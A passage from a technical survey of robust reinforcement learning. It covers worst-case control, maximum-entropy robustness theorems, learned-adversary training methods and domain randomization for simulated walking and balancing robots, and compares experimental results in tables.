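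A system with one state variable is simple enough to solve by hand. Let x be the distance from a target, u the controller's action and w a disturbance, and let the next position be

x′ = x + u + w

The cost of each step is x² + 90u², which penalizes control effort heavily. Without disturbances, the lowest total cost from state x has the form Px² for some number P. The controller minimizes 90u² + P(x + u)², which gives u = −Px / (90 + P). Substituting this back gives P² − P − 90 = 0, so P = 10. The ordinary optimal policy is therefore u = −0.1x, and the total cost from x = 1 is 10.

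With a constant push of w = 1, the ordinary policy gives x′ = 0.9x + 1, which settles at x = 10. There the controller's push exactly cancels the disturbance, so the system stays 10 units off target for as long as the disturbance lasts.

In the game with a disturbance penalty weight of b = 100, the cost per step becomes x² + 90u² − 100w². At the solution, u = −Px′/90 and w = Px′/100, so x′ = x / (1 + P/900). The equation for P is now P² − P − 900 = 0, so P is about 30.5 and the policy is roughly u = −0.33x. Under the constant push, the offset falls from 10 to about 3, but the policy's conservatism raises the undisturbed cost from x = 1 from 10 to about 19.5.

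Lowering the penalty on disturbances makes the worst-case disturbances larger and the controller more forceful. Below a penalty of 91, the game has no solution because no controller can keep the ratio that low.

| | Ordinary policy | Game, price 100 | Game, price approaching 91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | u = −0.1x | u ≈ −0.33x | u ≈ −x |
| Offset under a constant push of 1 | 10 | 3.05 | 1 |
| Cost per step under that push | 190 | 99.3 | 91 |
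| Undisturbed cost from x = 1 | 10 | 19.5 | 91 |

For these three policies, the cost per step under the constant push is also the highest ratio of cost to disturbance energy that any pattern of pushes can produce. Moving from the ordinary policy to the middle one cuts this ratio almost in half and roughly doubles the undisturbed cost. Moving from the middle policy to the last one cuts the ratio by only another 8% and raises the undisturbed cost almost fivefold.

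Random gusts in training would not have produced the firmer policy. If w has mean zero and is independent from step to step, the expected future cost after action u is 10(x + u)² plus 10 times the variance of w, apart from a constant. The variance term is the same for every action, so u = −0.1x remains optimal however strong the gusts are. This exact result depends on linear motion and squared costs, so it doesn't apply to a walker that can fall over. It also doesn't apply when a push lasts a whole episode. If each long episode had a constant push of +1 or −1, a firmer policy would have a lower cost even on average.

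The game also protects against errors in the model. Suppose the designer left out a push of δx, which grows with the distance from the target. Under the ordinary policy, x′ = (0.9 + δ)x, so the system becomes unstable once δ exceeds 0.1. The policy from the game with a penalty of 100 keeps it stable up to a δ of about 0.33. The small-gain theorem, which the survey also covers, generalizes this by showing that a bound on how much the system amplifies disturbances ensures stability against every modelling error below a corresponding size.

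### Worst-case distributions

The survey distinguishes three ways to plan when a parameter is uncertain. Robust optimization assumes the worst value in a set. Stochastic optimization averages over a known distribution of values. Distributionally robust optimization assumes the worst distribution in a set of distributions, and so falls between the other two in caution.

In reinforcement learning, the distributions are often those of the next state. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, take a nominal distribution p̂ and allow any distribution p within a limited Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of it:

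Σ p(s′) log[ p(s′) / p̂(s′) ] ≤ ε

The set of permitted distributions forms a ball around p̂, and ε is nature's budget. Finding the worst distribution in the ball looks like a search over every possible set of probabilities. A duality theorem that Hu and Hong published in 2013 reduces it to a search for one number, τ, called the temperature:

min over p of E_p[V] = max over τ > 0 of { −τ log E_p̂[ e^(−V/τ) ] − τε }

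The worst distribution multiplies each nominal probability by e^(−V/τ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Bad outcomes therefore gain probability and good ones lose it. The shift is strong at a low temperature and slight at a high one. (Kim and Sreenath write the formula in terms of 1/τ, so their parameter runs the other way.)

Suppose a walker has a 90% chance of staying upright on its next step, with a value of 100, and a 10% chance of stumbling, with a value of 0. The nominal average is 90. With a budget of ε = 0.1, the optimal temperature is about 88. The worst distribution raises the chance of a stumble from 10% to about 26%, which gives a robust value of about 74.

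Making the stumble certain would take a budget of log 10, or about 2.3. Kim and Sreenath use the same reasoning to criticize a common shortcut, which samples m possible next states and plans for the worst one. Treating the worst one as certain takes a budget of log m, so when the budget is smaller, the shortcut is more cautious than the stated set requires.

The method trains a neural network to predict a suitable temperature for each situation, so it doesn't have to solve for one at every step. It also trains on an ensemble of simulators with different physical parameters, giving more weight to those in which the current policy performs poorly. A second KL constraint keeps these weights close to their starting values.

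A KL ball can't account for outcomes that the nominal model rules out, which is a serious limitation for unexpected disturbances. If p̂(s′) = 0, any distribution that gives s′ positive probability has infinite divergence from p̂. The standard walker's simulator is deterministic once an episode has begun, so a KL ball around it contains only the simulator itself, whatever the budget. An ensemble helps because its members predict different next states, but nature can still only reweight outcomes that at least one member produces. Sets based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, don't have this restriction.

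### What maximum-entropy learning provably does

Some widely used algorithms may provide a degree of robustness without any explicit worst case. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards the agent for acting randomly as well as for doing the task:

J_ME(π; p, r) = E[ Σ ( r(s, a) + α H(π(· | s)) ) ]

H is the entropy of the policy's choice of action, which is higher when the choice is more random, and α sets the weight of this bonus. SAC, one of the algorithms in the chaos experiments, uses this bonus. Intuitively, a policy that has learned many ways of doing a task is less likely to fail when one of them stops working. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, illustrate this with a simulated robot that learned to push a puck to a goal. When they added an obstacle, the ordinary policy almost always hit it, while the maximum-entropy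 policy often went around.

Their proofs, which set α = 1, start with changes in the reward. If the reward is finite and the policy gives every action a positive probability, the maximum-entropy objective exactly equals the policy's lowest expected return over a certain set of altered reward functions. This result does not cover physical disturbances such as shoves or gusts.

For changes in the dynamics, Eysenbach and Levine prove a lower bound. The reward r must be positive and the randomness of the dynamics must have finite entropy. For an episode of T steps,

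min over p̃ of J_ME(π; p̃, r) ≥ exp[ J_ME(π; p, r̄) + log T ]

where p is the training dynamics and p̃ ranges over a set of altered dynamics. The reward on the right is a different, pessimistic one:

r̄ = (1/T) log r(s, a) + H[s′ | s, a]

Training on r̄ therefore raises a lower bound on the worst-case result for r. A corollary gives the same bound for the return without the entropy bonus when an adversary alters both the dynamics and the reward.

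The paper's title is accurate, provided "some" is read as a real restriction. The theorem doesn't show that the floor is close to the true worst case, or that maximum-entropy training finds the most robust policy. Eysenbach and Levine state that the method is not robust for the reward it trains on. Computing r̄ can also require knowing how random the dynamics are in each state, unless the randomness is the same everywhere. A deterministic simulator with continuous states, such as the walker's, doesn't satisfy the finite-entropy condition.

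The set of altered dynamics also depends on the policy. The total change to the dynamics is limited, but it can consist of a few large changes or many small ones. For discrete actions, this limit is at least T times the policy's average entropy, so a more random policy has a guarantee over a larger set. This fits Eysenbach and Levine's finding that robustness requires a fairly large α.

Later work has shown that a large α can be harmful. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example with α = 1. The agent first chooses between a good state and a bad one. In the good state, a tenth of the possible actions earn 1 point and the rest lose 20. In the bad state, every action loses 1 point.

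The best policy goes to the good state and acts precisely. But in the bad state the agent can act completely at random without losing any more reward, so the entropy bonus gives that state a higher score, about −0.3 against −0.6. SAC learned to choose the bad state, while PPO, trained without this objective, chose the good one. With α = 0.8 the good state would have scored higher, so the failure depends on how large the bonus is relative to the rewards.

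Zhang and colleagues also prove that they can add states to any task with continuous actions so that the maximum-entropy policy goes wrong at a chosen point while the true optimum stays the same. This shows that the problem is possible in any such task, but not how common it is. They report a realistic case in which SAC learned to fly a simulated quadrotor with simplified physics but always failed with more realistic physics, where PPO could succeed.

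*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proves a more basic limit. If a bonus depends only on the policy and the nominal dynamics, as entropy does, adding it to the nominal return can never give exactly the worst-case return over a set of altered dynamics. The proof uses a task in which every step earns the same reward. Changing the dynamics can't change the return there, so the bonus would have to be zero. Since the bonus doesn't depend on the reward, it would then have to be zero in every other task too. This result is compatible with Eysenbach and Levine's theorem, which gives only a lower bound and changes the reward.

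Ashlag and colleagues also prove that entropy training can make the worst episodes worse. For any entropy weight and any size of loss, there is a task in which the entropy-trained policy's CVaR, its average return over the worst episodes, is lower than the ordinary optimal policy's by that amount. Entropy training rewards varied behaviour, which can include risky routes.

Their experiments suggest that the kind of variety matters. They compared ordinary entropy, a bonus for varied actions, with a combination of that bonus and one for visiting many different states. When a large wall blocked part of a grid maze, agents with both bonuses did much better than agents with only the action bonus. With small obstacles scattered over the whole grid, both groups beat ordinary training, and the action bonus alone did slightly better than the combination. The advantage of the state bonus also shrank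 or disappeared when the learner estimated that bonus from only a few episodes.

Other recent results are more favourable to ordinary entropy. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) reports that combining it with penalties for failure produces policies that stay safe under stronger action noise than in training. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested noisy observations on two simulated dynamical systems. More entropy kept improving robustness in one system, but in the other it helped only up to a point and then reduced robustness. Entropy is probably best seen as a simple way to gain robustness to moderate noise and blocked routes, though designers have to tune its weight by testing.

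### What the guarantees cover

Like the guarantee for bounded gusts, each of these guarantees applies only to disturbances inside its set. Enlarging the set helps only to a limited extent, because it tends to make the policy more conservative.

The H-infinity guarantee covers pushes of any size and timing, but it applies only when the model is accurate. The linear model in the worked example places no limit on the motor's action. A constant push of 1 requires a steady action of −1, so if the motor can deliver only 0.5, the position drifts further away at every step and no policy can stop it. This is another form of the spare torque problem, and a designer who relied on the calculated ratio would miss it.

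The robust Markov decision process and the worked example also assume that the agent sees the true state. A joint sensor that is off by two degrees breaks this assumption even if the designer modelled the robot's body and surroundings exactly. Protecting against false observations requires a different formulation, in which nature also chooses what the agent sees.

Finally, the theorems apply to exact solutions. A computer can solve the robust equation when it can list the states, but a walker with 17 continuous readings has far too many states to list. Researchers instead approximate the value function and policy with neural networks, and training the policy against a second network that plays nature can be unstable. The worst-case return that such a method reports is an estimate. The true worst-case return is lower if the second network failed to find a more damaging disturbance inside the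 set.

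## Simulation experiments: training against a learned adversary

Exact worst-case planning is infeasible for a simulated walker, so researchers approximate it with two neural networks, one for the policy and one for the adversary. Most current methods build on robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL). In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained both networks together and tested the resulting policies on five simulated bodies.

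### Modelling errors as forces

RARL extends the idea behind Morimoto and Doya's pendulum, that a modelling error acts like an extra force. For example, suppose a torso of mass m carries an unmodelled load Δm, and a horizontal force F accelerates it at a rate a. Newton's second law gives (m + Δm)a = F, or

ma = F − Δm·a

The loaded torso therefore moves like the original one with an added force, −Δm·a, that opposes every acceleration.

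Randomizing only mass and friction may miss other differences between the simulation and the real world, whereas applied forces can mimic the effects of modeling errors that nobody listed. There are too many possible sequences of forces to try them all, so RARL trains an adversary to find the harmful ones.

The designer decides where the adversary can push. In the experiments it pushes on the middle of the pendulum's pole, the centre of a three-part swimmer, the foot of a one-legged hopper, both feet of the walker, or the torso and both feet of a two-legged "half-cheetah". The walker's adversary pushes only on the feet, so it can't exactly reproduce the effect of a heavier torso. Experiments are needed to show whether practice against foot forces prepares the walker for that change.

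Training goes as follows:

1. Both networks start with random weights.
2. The adversary's network stays fixed for a number of updates. Both networks act in the simulator, and the agent learns from the resulting episodes to raise its return.
3. The agent's network stays fixed while the adversary learns to lower the same return.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, for 100 rounds on the pendulum and 500 on the other bodies.

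Both networks see the full state at every step, and both learn with TRPO, an algorithm that limits how much each update can change a policy. The adversary has to keep learning, or the agent could memorise its pushes. The designer caps the adversary's force. A cap of zero gives ordinary training, and too high a cap can prevent the agent from ever succeeding.

When the pendulum's cart is moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary has learned to push the pole in the direction of travel. The cart then has to go even faster to stay under the pole, and may run out of track. A push the other way would do less harm, because the cart could slow down.

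### What RARL gained

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starts, and compared them with policies from TRPO alone. The best policy from each method earned these returns without any disturbance:

| Task | TRPO alone | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
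| Walker2D | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

Comparing each method's best run out of 50, RARL gained 7% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Walker2D, and lost about 1% on Swimmer and Hopper. The best run depends partly on luck, but the averages over all 50 favour RARL on every task except the pendulum, where the two methods tied. This is surprising, since guarding against disturbances usually lowers performance when there are none. One possible reason is that the adversary's pushes make the agent practise in a wider range of states.

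RARL's policies also did better when Pinto and colleagues changed the torso's mass or the friction, and when they trained a new adversary against each finished policy. The mass and friction tests are better evidence of robustness to unfamiliar disturbances, because the new adversary was of the same kind as the one in training. Their results suggest that training with pushes on the feet partly prepares a walker for a heavier torso.

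However, the agents trained with TRPO alone were not pushed during training, so the comparison can't show whether the adversary had to learn or whether random pushes would have worked as well.

Later comparisons are less favourable to RARL. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, compared it with ordinary SAC on 15 tasks. RARL scored 10.1% higher on robustness to changes in properties such as mass and friction, but 5.7% lower on a separate measure of performance. They attribute such losses to adversarial forces strong enough to hinder learning.

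### Alternating updates can destabilise a simple system

In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Zhang, Hu and Başar examined RARL on linear systems with squared costs, where the correct solution is already known from control theory. They found that alternating updates, in which each learner greedily improves against the other, "can easily destabilize the system".

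The one-variable system from the H-infinity example shows how this can happen. Its position follows x′ = x + u + w. At each step, the controller's penalty is x² + 90u², and the adversary's penalty for a push w is 100w². If the controller stays fixed at the ordinary policy, u = −0.1x, while the adversary learns, the adversary can cancel the controller exactly by pushing with w = 0.1x, and x stays constant. Each step then adds 1.9x² to the controller's penalty but only x² to the adversary's.

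The adversary therefore gains 0.9x² on every step indefinitely. If it pushes slightly harder, x grows without limit and it gains even more. Its learning problem has no best solution, and every improvement destabilizes the system further. The policy u ≈ −0.33x removes this incentive because it keeps the cost below 100 per unit of disturbance energy.

The remedy is to keep the controller among such policies throughout training. A NeurIPS review of the paper (2020) describes a double loop of updates that does this for linear systems, and notes that truly linear systems are rare in practice. The result shows that instability isn't just a side effect of large neural networks, but we can't use it to estimate how often RARL fails on a walker, which isn't linear.

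### Overfitting to one opponent

Even when training is stable, the agent may learn to beat only the adversary it trained with. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot walking east while an adversary blows wind from the north or south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north. It can then fall over when the wind stops or comes from the south.

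If the adversary switches to the south, the robot learns to lean south, and the two can keep switching in response to each other without settling. In game theory, a pair of fixed policies is a pure equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. Some games have no pure equilibrium, only a mixed one, in which the players choose at random among several policies. A single adversary network usually can't represent a random choice between strong north wind all day and strong south wind all day. If it adds random noise at every step instead, the gusts largely cancel out.

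Vinitsky and colleagues therefore trained the agent against several adversaries, picking one at random for each episode. Each adversary adds torques to the agent's own, up to a quarter of the agent's limit. Nothing in the method makes the adversaries differ except their random starting weights and the randomness of training.

To test for overfitting, they took adversaries from one training run and set them against agents from another. Agents that had trained with one adversary scored well against it but very badly against the others. Agents that had trained with three did well against nearly all of them. The result could also mean that the adversaries in groups of three were weaker, so Vinitsky and colleagues ran a second test without adversaries, in which they raised the friction of some body parts and lowered that of others. These are the average returns over eight such tests and ten training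 runs:

| Body | No adversary | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant (four legs) | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Training against a group of adversaries worked much better than training against one on Hopper and moderately better on HalfCheetah, but made almost no difference on Ant. In another set of tests, which varied the torso's mass and the overall friction, Hopper agents trained against one adversary scored slightly lower than those trained without any (1,094 versus 1,182). Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that Pinto and colleagues had better results with one adversary because Pinto's team chose by hand where it applied force.

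Adding more adversaries eventually stops helping. On Hopper, the benefit peaked at about three, possibly because the total amount of training was fixed, so each adversary got less of it.

Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, show that training can also get stuck when a pure equilibrium does exist. In their example, the agent chooses a number θ, the adversary chooses ω, and the agent's payoff is

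f(θ, ω) = θ²ω² − θω

The equilibrium is θ = ω = 0, but the slope of f is also zero for both players everywhere on the curve θω = 0.5, so an algorithm that follows the slope stops there. The payoff on this curve is −0.25, the lowest possible value, and the agent could do better by moving either way. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that standard methods end up on the curve if they start with θω above 0.5.

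To fix this, they add random noise to the updates of both networks, a technique called Langevin dynamics. The noise can move the learners off the curve, and it lets training explore a range of policies instead of settling on one. On eight simulated bodies, with five training runs each, agents trained this way handled changed masses better than agents trained with two standard methods for the same game. The method also succeeded on the pendulum, where an earlier method had failed.

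In a further experiment, Kamalaruban and colleagues removed the adversary but kept the noise, and the resulting policies did as well as those from standard adversarial training, or better. Some of the gain may therefore come from noisier learning rather than from practice against an opponent. In tests by Reddi and colleagues, the noisy method was 20% more robust than SAC but scored 16.6% lower on performance.

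### How strong the adversary should be

Toppling a simulated walker is easier than learning to walk, so the adversary often improves faster than the agent. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, warn that an adversary that is too strong can bias the training data and even make the final policy less robust. If the walker falls within a few steps in every episode, it gets little practice at walking.

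*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (Liu, Kuang and Wang, 2024) measured the effect of the adversary's strength. The adversary perturbs actions, as in Tessler and colleagues' weighted-average model for steady forces. With a weight of 0.01 on the adversary, policies kept their nominal performance. At 0.2, nominal performance fell sharply on Hopper and HalfCheetah, but most policies lost a smaller share of their return when the mass changed.

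*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) studies this trade-off in a linear system whose controller faces both random noise and an adversary with an average power limit of ε. Setting ε to zero gives the ordinary control problem, while removing only the noise gives the H-infinity problem. Neural networks may add another difficulty. According to *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, ordinary training tends to settle on policies that perform well when undisturbed but are vulnerable to attack.

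Liu and colleagues adjust the weight during training according to how far apart the agent's and adversary's actions are, instead of fixing it in advance. They tested the method on Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, with 121 combinations of mass and friction for each. It outperformed both SAC and a fixed weight on all four, most clearly on Hopper and Walker. However, the adjustment rule is unclear, because the text describes weakening the adversary when its action is close to the agent's, but the formula strengthens it as the actions get closer.

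Reddi and colleagues control how well the adversary chooses its pushes, not how hard it can push. Their adversary picks action a in state s with probability proportional to

exp( −J(s, a) / α )

where J(s, a) is the agent's expected return after that push, and α is a temperature. Suppose one push would leave the agent with a return of 90 and another with 100. At α = 100 the adversary picks the more harmful push about 52% of the time, and at α = 5 about 88%. As α approaches zero, it always picks the worst.

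The QARL method starts with a high temperature, so the agent first learns to move while the adversary pushes almost at random. It then lowers the temperature in small steps, as long as the agent's return stays above a set minimum. On the 15 tasks, QARL scored 4.2% higher than SAC on performance and 48.7% higher on robustness.

Gradually raising the adversary's maximum force, the more obvious approach, did much worse. It scored 14.7% below SAC on performance and 3.3% below on robustness, even though Reddi and colleagues used a similar automatic schedule. Part of the difference may arise because a skilled adversary with little force can still find the few pushes that do the most harm.

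### Limiting disturbances by their cost

H-infinity control suggests another solution, which is to make the adversary justify the size of its pushes. Zhai and colleagues use a constraint known as a dissipation inequality. In its general form, it requires that on every step

V(x′) − V(x) ≤ b·w² − cost

where V is a kind of stored energy that is never negative, w is the disturbance and b is a fixed number. When we add up the steps of an episode, all the V terms cancel except the first and last. If V starts at zero, the total cost can't exceed b times the disturbance energy, which is the H-infinity bound.

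For a legged robot, the cost could measure lost speed and poor balance, and w could measure the force of a shove. A gait that satisfied the inequality could slow down under a hard shove, but it could lose only a little speed or balance under a light touch. Reddi and colleagues point out that Zhai and colleagues' method requires more knowledge of the system than RARL does. In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) add that constraints of this type require extra tuning and computation.

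Lee and Lee's own method, CoDRA, needs neither a constraint nor a fixed b. It builds the limit into the objective:

J = J₁ / J₂

J₁ is the expected discounted cost and J₂ is the expected discounted sum of the squared disturbances. The controller minimises this ratio and the adversary maximises it. Because the slope of a ratio is numerically awkward, they use its logarithm, ln J₁ − ln J₂. The directions of improvement are then

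controller: reduce J₁ by following ∇J₁ / J₁

adversary: follow ∇J₁ / J₁ − ∇J₂ / J₂

Dividing by J₁ changes the size of the controller's steps but not their direction, so the ratio affects the controller only through the pushes the adversary applies. Doubling every push quadruples J₂, so it helps the adversary only if the cost more than quadruples. The adversary can still gain from a push that topples the pendulum, because a fall greatly increases the cost, but it gains little by pushing harder than that.

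The pendulum starts slightly off balance, so it incurs some cost even without a push. As the pushes shrink to zero, J₂ does too, and the ratio grows without limit. An adversary that maximized the ratio exactly would therefore hardly push at all. Lee and Lee weaken this incentive by adding 1 to the denominators, and they also add exploration noise to the adversary's pushes. A true H-infinity ratio avoids the problem because the system starts exactly at its target. Lee and Lee state that their method has no H-infinity guarantee.

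They tested CoDRA on a single pendulum and a double one, each balanced on a moving cart, with 20 training runs per method. Every method used DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. Lee and Lee removed the adversaries before testing and applied a constant sideways force instead. On the double pendulum, where a fall ends the episode and adds a penalty of 10, CoDRA had the lowest cost at every force:

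| Constant force | CoDRA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random pushes) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random pushes) |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |

At a force of 4, CoDRA fell in 8% of episodes, while the methods without random pushes fell in 54% to 100%. At a force of 6, which is above the adversary's training limit of 5, CoDRA fell in 78% of episodes and its advantage was barely distinguishable from chance.

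Lee and Lee also halved or doubled the mass of each link, with no force applied. CoDRA had the lowest cost in eight of the nine combinations. In the ninth, with a light lower link and a heavy upper one, its cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for a method whose adversary occasionally replaces the agent's action. Averaged over all nine combinations, CoDRA was not clearly better than training with random pushes.

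The results for the single pendulum are quite different:

| Method | No force | Force of 6 | Worst mass combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DDPG | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Randomized masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Adversary sometimes replaces the action | 4.24 | 43.33 | 20.28 |
| Adversary's action blended in | 8.17 | 34.66 | 28.73 |
| Random pushes | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
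| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

CoDRA wasn't the best in any column. The two methods that perturb actions were the most conservative, with the highest costs when there was no force, and neither beat ordinary DDPG under a force of 6.

The random-push method allows a comparison between learned and random pushes, which the original RARL experiments lacked. On the double pendulum, random pushes helped a lot but CoDRA helped more, so learning the pushes seems to matter. The comparison is less fair on the single pendulum because the random pushes had a standard deviation of 3, so about 40% of them exceeded the learned adversary's force limit of 2.5.

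It is also unclear how much of CoDRA's advantage on the double pendulum comes from robustness. Even without any disturbing force, ordinary DDPG's cost was about 30 times CoDRA's, so DDPG had not properly learned the undisturbed task. CoDRA may have helped partly by making the basic task easier to learn, in which case training an ordinary algorithm for longer might close some of the gap.

### Adjusting probabilities instead of pushes

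Kim and Sreenath argue that learned adversaries have blind spots, which can make training unstable and policies too cautious. Their network predicts the temperature in the duality formula instead of choosing pushes, so the divergence budget replaces the cap on force.

If the values and nominal probabilities are accurate, a poor temperature prediction from the network makes the estimate more cautious, because every temperature except the best one gives too low a value in the duality formula. In the earlier example of a walker that might stumble, the true worst-case value was about 74, at a temperature of 88. A temperature of 20 would give about 43, and a temperature of 500 about 39. By contrast, if an adversary that chooses pushes misses the most damaging one, the worst case looks better than it is.

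An adversary that applies forces can push a walker into postures that never occur in the undisturbed simulator and that reweighting the simulator's outcomes therefore can't produce.

### Easing off when the agent is in danger

Training an agent to avoid risk is closely related to training it against an adversary. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* relies on an equivalence between the two for agents that weight bad returns exponentially. Pan and colleagues (2019) had earlier developed a risk-averse version of RARL that trains several value estimators and treats disagreement among them as a sign of danger.

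Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, measure danger directly from the body's state. Their method, RACER, gives the adversary the reward

−( r + R(s) )

where r is the agent's reward and R(s) is a risk score. For the walker, the score rises when the torso drops below 1.2 metres, leans, or moves faster than 2 metres per second. The adversary loses reward while the walker is close to falling, so it has some reason to leave it alone. The two rewards no longer add up to zero, which makes the game only partly competitive.

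The speed term may have the opposite effect. The test task is running, so a walker that does well raises both r and R(s), and the adversary gains even more by slowing it down.

RACER also changes how the networks estimate value. SAC trains two estimators and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating value. Under attack, the two estimates can differ widely, and the lower one then falls far below the true value, so RACER adds a penalty on the difference between them.

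In one experiment on the running walker, easing off in dangerous states led to higher returns than ignoring the danger. Pushing harder in those states made training much less stable. Wu and colleagues then trained new adversaries against finished policies on four tasks, with five training runs per method. RACER had the highest average score on each task. On the running walker, it scored 300, compared with 258 for RARL and 254 for QARL.

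These differences are small relative to the spread between runs. RACER's lead over RARL on the walker is only about 1.4 standard errors. On the hopper standing task, RACER averaged 190 with a standard deviation of 191. The hopper's robustness score also rose and fell irregularly as Wu and colleagues increased the penalty for disagreement, which suggests five runs are too few to tune the penalty reliably.

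The same results raise doubts about QARL's advantage. Wu and colleagues used the original QARL code and settings, but QARL scored slightly lower than RARL on the walker and hopper and higher only on the cheetah. On the fourth task, balancing a pole, nearly all the SAC-based methods scored about 498.

### Whether the gains carry over to larger bodies

Kamalaruban and colleagues' simplified model gives a theoretical reason for doubt. In it, standard training succeeds only if it starts close enough to the equilibrium in every direction where the game is badly shaped, and the chance of such a start falls exponentially with the number of these directions. Larger bodies need policies with more inputs and outputs, so their games probably have more badly shaped directions, though real training problems don't split into separate directions as neatly as the model assumes.

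The results on Ant fit this concern. Its ordinary policy averaged a return of 6,336 when Vinitsky and colleagues varied the torso's mass and overall friction, but only 2,908 when they varied the friction of separate body parts. That left plenty of room for improvement, yet training against the best group of adversaries raised the average only to 3,272. The adversaries' inability to reproduce uneven friction can't fully explain this, because added torques can't reproduce it on Hopper either, and there the return more than tripled.

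Other experiments are more encouraging. Liu and colleagues report an improvement on Humanoid, although it was less marked than on Hopper and Walker. Reddi and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to cross a maze while an adversary blew wind across part of it. Training with RARL settled on a policy that didn't reach the goal. With QARL, the robot learned to anchor one leg to the ground and move with the others, and it withstood winds up to four times as strong as those in training. Because the experiment used one robot, one maze and the same kind of disturbance in training and testing, it shows only that adversarial training can work on a larger body.

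CoDRA has not yet been tested this way, since Lee and Lee tried it only on pendulums. A useful next experiment on adversary populations would give Ant both more adversaries and more training. Vinitsky and colleagues kept total training fixed, so we can't tell from their results whether five adversaries were too few for a four-legged body or had too little training.

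## Simulation experiments: training on randomized conditions

Domain randomization has no adversary and leaves the choice of disturbances to chance. The algorithm is short:

1. The designer lists the properties of the simulator that may differ in deployment and gives each one a range.
2. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a value for every property on the list.
3. The policy acts in the resulting environment, usually without access to the values.
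4. After a batch of episodes, the learning algorithm updates the policy to raise its average return over the batch. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

*From Experts to a Generalist* (2025), a study of humanoid robots, gives a typical list of randomized conditions. Friction ranges from 0.5 to 1.25, the mass of each body part from 80% to 120% of its usual value, and the delay before a command takes effect from 20 to 40 milliseconds. The simulator also pushes the robot every 10 seconds. A designer can randomize anything the simulator can alter, including which of a language model agent's tool calls fail.

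Because only one network is learning, training avoids the cycling and instability that trouble adversarial methods.

### Training on the worst episodes

If p stands for the drawn values and P for the distribution they come from, domain randomization looks for

max over π of E over p from P of J(π, p)

A worst-case method would replace this average over p with a minimum. Suppose three hopping policies each face the same ten environments:

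| Policy | Returns | Average | Average of worst two | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3,500 in eight, 1,000 in two | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Moderate | 3,000 in nine, 2,200 in one | 2,920 | 2,600 | 2,200 |
| Cautious | 2,500 in all ten | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

Domain randomization selects the fast policy, and worst-case training selects the cautious one. The moderate policy has the best average over the worst 20% of outcomes (CVaR at 20%).

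*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) turned this middle course into a training method. Each round draws 240 environments, runs one episode in each, and updates the policy using only the worst-performing fraction ε of the episodes. With ε = 0.1, the policy learns from 24 episodes per round. Setting ε = 1 uses every episode, which is ordinary domain randomization.

Starting with a small ε made training unstable, because the policy trained on too few good episodes to learn how to succeed. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used ε = 1 for the first half of training. CeSoR, the method that learned the long path around the guard, later used a similar gradual narrowing.

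They trained simulated hoppers with varying torso mass, floor friction, joint damping and joint inertia, then tested them on a grid of these values:

| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One environment with average values | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
| All episodes (ε = 1) | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Worst 10% (ε = 0.1) | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| Worst 5% (ε = 0.05) | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

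Randomization alone nearly doubled the mean return. Concentrating training on the worst 10% then lowered the mean by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile. A return of about 2,500 roughly means the hopper stayed up for the whole episode. By that measure, at least a quarter of episodes ended in a fall after ordinary randomization, compared with between 5% and 10% after training on the worst 10%.

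The benefit doesn't grow steadily as ε shrinks. Policies trained on the worst 40% or 50% of episodes had slightly lower 10th-percentile returns than policies trained on all episodes. The method also runs only one episode in each environment, so it can't separate the effect of a bad environment from chance.

### Letting the ranges grow

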